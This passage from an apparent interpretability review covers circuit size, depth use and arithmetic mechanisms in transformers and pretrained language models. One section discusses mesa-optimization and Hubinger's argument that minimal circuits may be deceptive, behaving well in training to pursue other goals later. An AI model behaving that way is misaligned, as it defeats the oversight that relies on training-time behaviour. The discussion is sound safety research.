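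*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the maximum-margin solution for addition modulo p in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the runner-up's, on the input where that gap is smallest. An earlier theorem shows that, for networks of this kind, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible for a given norm as the penalty on weights approaches zero. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each active neuron in the maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears. For p = 113, the result requires at least 448 neurons and the solution uses all 56 frequencies, whereas trained transformers use only three to five.

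The result depends on the choice of norm, which here is the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its contribution to this sum by eight, so the two are proportional. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, so doubling the weights multiplies the penalty by only four while the output still grows eightfold. Weight decay therefore favors concentrating the same total penalty in fewer frequencies.

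To estimate roughly how much this matters, we can compare the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network with all 56, dividing the same fixed total cost equally among the frequencies in each case.

| | 5 frequencies | All 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if output is proportional to cost | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| Gap if output grows as cost to the power 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Bits needed to say which frequencies | 22 | 0 |

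Using every frequency gives about twice the gap under Morwani and colleagues' norm, but a smaller gap under the rule for squares. This difference might also explain McCracken and colleagues' finding that plain MLPs use every frequency unless they have a trained embedding or a second hidden layer. In a plain ReLU network, output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, but each further trained layer makes output grow faster than that sum. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

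The last row shows that the goals of using few components and having a short description can conflict too. "Use every frequency equally" is a shorter instruction than a list of five frequencies, since there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five from 56.

A network with a low norm can still have more components than it needs, such as the surplus neurons in networks trained on modular addition. The spare induction heads, and the six or eight neurons used for a task that needs four, are also evidence against the idea that training finds the fewest components. Training can still greatly reduce the number, though, and Merrill and colleagues found a drop from 1,000 neurons to fewer than ten.

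There is less evidence about description length. Huang and colleagues decompiled a copying model at two points in training, and the later program was more complicated than the earlier one.

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, offer a different kind of support, based on running time. They count a task as captured if a transformer that has learned from inputs up to some size needs only a few more examples to handle much larger ones, with the number of extra examples growing at most logarithmically with input size.

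One theoretical result bounds the computation time of tasks that infinitely wide transformers can learn in a standard theoretical setting. In this setting, the network's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. For inputs of T tokens, each similarity takes on the order of T³ steps to estimate, and the number of examples grows only logarithmically, so an algorithm can compute the prediction in little more than T³ steps. The network therefore can't solve a task on most inputs if every algorithm that does so takes longer. With a further assumption about how wide networks approach the infinite limit, the bound drops to little more than T² and also covers networks that learn new features.

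In the experiments, transformers captured induction, sorting and, on average, string matching, but not shortest paths, maximum flow or parsing with a context-free grammar. The bound predicts the failure on parsing. It allows shortest paths and maximum flow, so something else must have prevented the networks from capturing those two tasks, even with 40 layers.

The analysis is only weak evidence that training prefers small circuits. An ordinary transformer of fixed size already takes on the order of T² steps per prediction, whatever it has learned. Surprisingly, infinite width doesn't help a network learn slower algorithms, even though it would let the network represent almost any function. The bound limits which tasks a transformer can capture, but it doesn't show that training picks the smallest or fastest of several circuits for the same task.

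### Could a minimal circuit have goals of its own?

Training might produce a model that contains an optimizer, a process that searches for whatever best serves some goal, and that goal might differ from the one the model's designers intended. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that a preference for small circuits would rule this out. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, calls the phenomenon mesa-optimization. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained the name as the opposite of meta-optimization, because the extra optimization happens one level below the training process instead of above it.

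In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relying on it. The search might find what he calls a daemon, an agent that predicts well only because bad predictors don't survive. When conditions change, the daemon may give predictions that serve its own goals instead. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit for a task, meaning the Boolean circuit with the fewest possible gates, is always free of daemons.

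Intuitively, the smallest circuit that makes a given set of predictions should not contain a daemon, because a daemon needs extra gates to represent its goal and work out that predicting well will serve it. If we cut out that reasoning and kept the predictions, we would have a smaller circuit, so the original can't have been the smallest.

A daemon could be obfuscated, with its parts so scrambled that nobody can separate them efficiently. *Open question* points out that no efficient procedure could then turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that still does the task. This rules out the most direct kind of proof, though a smaller circuit might still exist.

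Hubinger's reply, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), argues that the smallest circuit for a task can probably be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit for some task works by search, and argues that we can then construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The argument doesn't establish how often such tasks come up in practice.

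A simpler example is the task of predicting a game opponent's moves when the opponent is itself an optimizer. The smallest accurate predictor may contain a copy of the opponent, including its goals. If the opponent plays harmlessly in the training games and differently afterwards, the copy will too. The optimizer was already part of the task, so this example doesn't show that searching for a small circuit creates one. Such a search may still never create a daemon when the task doesn't contain one.

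Even a proof that minimal circuits are safe might not apply to trained transformers, because training doesn't minimize the number of gates. The kind of smallness that training favours also matters. A penalty on computation disfavours a deceptive model, because such a model has to use computation to work out how to behave. But a penalty on description length could favour a general search procedure with a simple goal, because its description may be very short. Weight decay doesn't directly penalize computation or description length, and it isn't known whether a model with goals of its own would have a higher or lower weight norm than one without.

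## Algorithmic circuits in pretrained language models

Most of the circuits described so far come from networks trained on a single task. A language model trained on general text uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and nobody chooses its training data to teach a particular algorithm. Some mechanisms from the small models reappear in language models, including induction heads and representations of numbers arranged on circles, but the circuits are usually much larger. In this section, "circuit size" means the size of a pruned circuit in one trained model, except for small models trained from scratch.

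### Indirect objects: 26 heads or two

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification into seven classes. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route, which starts with previous-token heads.
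2. At the final word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this position from the second "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final word, attend to names in the sentence and copy them. The position from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The circuit has a depth of three through the duplicate-token route and four through the induction route. The remaining two classes are negative heads, which lower the correct name's score, and backup heads, which copy names only when the regular name movers are missing.

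Much of this circuit is redundant. It keeps 87% of the full model's gap between the scores of the two names, and a version with about half the heads does about as well. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5%. They suspect that dropout during training led the model to develop backup heads. But the 26-head circuit is also incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the results differed by up to 87% of the original gap.

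A far smaller network can do a simplified version of the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and no MLP. Each input is three names, such as "John Mary John", between a start marker and an end marker. The first two names differ, and the third repeats one of them. The network has to output the name that appears once, and it does so correctly for every sequence.

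The two heads divide the work. The first attends to the first two names and raises both their scores. The second raises the right name and lowers the repeated one. In an idealized version, the contributions look like this:

| | Right name | Repeated name | Names not in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second head | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The real heads are less tidy, and the second also has some effect in the direction of the first.

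With only one head, the network gives each of the two names a probability of about one half. A head uses the same matrix for every name it reads, so it tends to raise all their scores or lower them all. If it raises them, the repeated name scores at least as high on average, because it appears twice. If it lowers them, names that aren't in the input score higher. Two heads can avoid this problem if one raises the scores of the first two names and the other lowers the score of the third. Adhikari's network seems to do something similar. When Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding, so that only their positions differed, the second head attended mostly to the third name.

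### Why GPT-2's circuit is larger

Adhikari argues that circuits in large pretrained models may be overly complex because the models have to perform many tasks at once. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the small network has a much easier task. Its six possible names and two templates give only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all 60, so its perfect score was on its training data. The repeated name is also always in third position. GPT-2 small has to find names at varying positions in 15 kinds of sentence and rank a name above every other word it might write. It scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as wrong if any other token scores higher.

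Adhikari's results include evidence that a circuit can become complex even when the network learns only one task. Adhikari trained a second network, with two layers of one head each, on the same 60 sequences. Its second layer came to depend on its first, although the two heads could have worked independently, as in the one-layer solution. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%. Adhikari suggests that training finds such a two-step circuit more easily than two separate heads.

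Retraining GPT-2 small on the task doesn't bring it close to two heads either. Senthil Kumar alternated pruning with light retraining and still had 24 heads left, though the model started from weights already trained on general text. A cleaner test would train small networks on the full range of sentences, with and without other tasks, and compare the circuits.

### Adding two-digit numbers with circles

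Arithmetic gives a closer comparison, because small networks and language models both seem to use waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three language models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Each number is a single token, so the models don't have to line up digits.

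Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number as a point on a generalized helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and four pairs of coordinates place it on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, the model has to add 6/10 of a turn and 9/10 of a turn. The result is 15/10, the same position as 5/10, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, the result is 95/100 of a turn. That circle alone could give the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, versus 36 on the circle of period 10. The shorter periods therefore probably make the answer more reliable, as the extra frequencies do in modular addition.

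To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in a description of the right one. They measured how much this raised the right answer's logit, using the layer where the increase was largest for each description.

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's full vector for the number | 8.34 |
| The helix, with nine coordinates | 7.21 |
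| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

So nine coordinates contain most of what the model uses for addition, compared with 4,096 in the full vector. The helix also did well on subtraction, but it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Language models probably represent numbers with additional structure that these tasks use.

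In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into scores for the answer. Twenty heads give 84% of the effect of all 448, and 11 MLPs give 95% of the effect of all 28. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, are enough to answer 80% of the prompts. The circuit is large compared with the 57-parameter model that adds ten-digit numbers, but GPT-J has to recognize a hundred number tokens instead of ten digits.

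Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. They show which MLPs turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but not how the MLPs perform this central step. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, as small networks do. The helix for the sum also has less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, with numbers and answers up to 1,000. The circuit they found consists of a few attention heads, the first MLP and the MLPs in the second half of the network. It keeps 96% of the model's performance, measured on prompts that the full model answers correctly.

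About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later MLP layers, or 3,200 in total, are enough for each operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and these increases add up. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such pattern.

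Nikankin and colleagues then ablated the neurons for one rule at a time. Average accuracy fell 29 percentage points from 95% on problems to which the rule applied, and less on other problems. The remaining rules presumably make up for most of the lost neurons' contribution. The researchers also examined the model's errors. Problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of them didn't cause the errors. But these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

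The rules accumulate gradually during training. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating the neurons relevant to a problem destroyed accuracy even at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic. Nothing like grokking appears in the checkpoints studied, but the first is from step 23,000 of 143,000, so the analysis would miss a change before then.

### Two paths to the same sum

Anthropic gave a third account in 2025, when it traced two-digit addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, it found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out the final digit exactly, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the estimate is in the nineties and the final digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

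This method doesn't need a separate carry, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to leave one candidate with the right final digit. Longer numbers need a correspondingly more precise estimate, so the method doesn't extend to ten digits as easily as the small adders' carrying does.

The three accounts have much in common. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 and activates above a threshold will respond to sums ending in, say, 4, 5 or 6. One that reads the circle of period 100 will respond to a range of sums. These neurons implement the kind of rules that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued, and they correspond to Anthropic's exact and approximate paths.

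Researchers still disagree about whether the rules depend on a shared representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues treat waves as only part of the mechanism and the neurons as largely independent. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, at some layers, replacing the last position's vector with a nine-coordinate helix for the sum has more effect than replacing it using the 27 directions in which the vectors vary most. This is good evidence of a shared representation in GPT-J. The evidence is weaker for Llama models, on which Nikankin and colleagues concentrated, and the mechanisms may differ between models. To compare the accounts directly, researchers could remove the helix for the sum from one model and check which of the catalogued neurons stop responding correctly.

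### Whether harder problems use more layers

Transformers trained directly on pointer following or permutation tracking use more layers for longer problems. Pretrained models seem to do this much less. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed the early part of a text, and measured how much this changed the processing of later tokens. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. For instance, if layer 10 has an effect of 3 and layer 20 an effect of 1, the score is 12.5.

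The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Layers in the second half of the network had little effect on later tokens, though they still mattered for the token being predicted. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model uses a fixed amount of computation for every input and that its later layers refine its predictions.

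Linear maps trained to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B worked best between layers the same fraction of the way through each model. This suggests that the deeper 14B model spreads similar computation over more layers instead of adding new steps at the end.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model switches from erasing and rewriting information to strengthening what is already there. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, the switch came at layer 43 of 64 on everyday sentence completion and at layer 46 on both school mathematics and competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their depth either, so their advantage seems to come from writing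 more steps rather than from doing more in each forward pass.

These measurements are rough. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable, and one metric gives the same small model an effective depth of 20, 1 and 24 layers on the three datasets. Both studies also averaged over many answer tokens. A hard problem may need a longer answer without needing more computation per token, and averaging could hide a few tokens that do need more.

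### A more controlled test

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by requiring a one-token answer. Its prompts are short family stories. If a story mentions Michael's son John and John's sister Elizabeth, for example, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The model has to combine between two and ten relationships, depending on the story.

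The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the residual stream partway through the network, which shows the answer the model would output if it stopped there. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to easy stories began to appear several layers before correct answers to hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Causal patching showed that models generally start passing information between words earlier when the story is longer.

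Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited. Many of these models did poorly on long stories, so a late rise in accuracy may partly reflect weak answers. The patching tests on pretrained models mostly used stories about siblings. In more varied stories, information still left the relationship words earlier when the story was long, but didn't reach the final position earlier. The number of relationships is also an imperfect measure of the steps required, since adding another sibling to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged.

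Training on the task produced a clearer effect. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways:

| | Small changes to attention weights only | All weights free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stories of trained lengths | solved | solved |
| Stories with 11 to 15 relationships | solved about as well | accuracy fell |
| Ordinary language modelling | kept | lost |
| Layer at which correct answers appear | about the same for easy and hard stories | later for harder stories |
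| Layers that pass information between words | more for longer stories | more for longer stories, and more overall |

The right-hand column suggests that models doing language modelling normally use some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens. This partly supports Adhikari's point about the pressure of many tasks. But here, removing that pressure made the models spread one task over more layers, which isn't the same as finding a smaller circuit. Those models also failed on longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models had no spare depth.

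Csordás and colleagues also found that 244-million-parameter models they trained from scratch on mathematics processed later steps in deeper layers. A fine-tuned Llama model did not do this in most of the examples they tried. The from-scratch result comes from only four examples, but it fits the results on small networks and suggests that training data and objective matter as well as architecture.

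*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reports a search, run separately for each input, for ways to skip or repeat a model's layers that produce the right answer. Harder inputs more often required such changes in most of the models, and accuracy rose with the number of layers run. Extra depth therefore seems useful for hard problems, even if pretrained models don't use their existing layers that way. Some of the successes may be luck, however, because trying more sequences of layers gives more chances to hit the right answer.

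### Circuits across training and model size

A circuit's algorithm can stay the same while its components change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 checkpoints over 300 billion training tokens. It covered four tasks, which were indirect object identification, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement. For each task, it used a fast approximation to ablation to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

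In Pythia-160M, one attention head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the indirect-object task. To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured what share of each step in the circuit depended on the expected kind of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. These shares stayed roughly stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

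The circuits appear to use the same overall method, with small differences. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. Heads that suppress repeated names help with the task in Pythia, but the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's score.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits for the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only about half a dozen model sizes, the lower correlations could easily be due to chance. If the trend is real, task difficulty can't explain it, because the task was the same for every model. The extra nodes also did little to improve performance, since all but the smallest model performed similarly by the end of training. Circuit size also fluctuated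 during training without any clear pattern. The number of components is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a task requires, even when the algorithm is the same.

Tigges and colleagues caution that these are simple tasks from one family of models. More complex tasks may allow several algorithms, and larger models could switch to one that small models can't learn. Wang and colleagues' early look at GPT-2 medium hints at this. A small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

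### Uncontrolled data and uncertain boundaries

In a modular-addition experiment, researchers choose which sums to train the network on and test it on the others. A pretrained model's training text probably included many of the 10,000 two-digit sums, so a right answer doesn't show whether the model computed or memorized it. The arithmetic studies find internal structure that a stored list of answers wouldn't need, but they can't establish which training examples produced it. Researchers would have to train comparable models on text with selected sums removed to find out. Training data also complicates comparisons across model sizes. All the Pythia models were trained on the same dataset, which may be why their circuits resemble each other, and the circuits of models trained on different text might differ more.

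The choice of method also determines which components count as part of a circuit. For identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads, their simpler alternative has about half as many, and Senthil Kumar's matched-accuracy circuit in the unmodified model has 61. Kantamneni and Tegmark aimed for 80% of the total effect when choosing attention heads but 95% when choosing MLPs. Swapping these thresholds would change both counts.

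Attribution graphs add another layer of approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traces the calculation through the replacement, so the graph can contain steps that the original model carries out differently. Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2's greater-than task, where researchers had already worked out the circuit by other means. The method recovered meaningful structure, but there were hints that the replacement divides the mechanism into different parts than the earlier analysis did.
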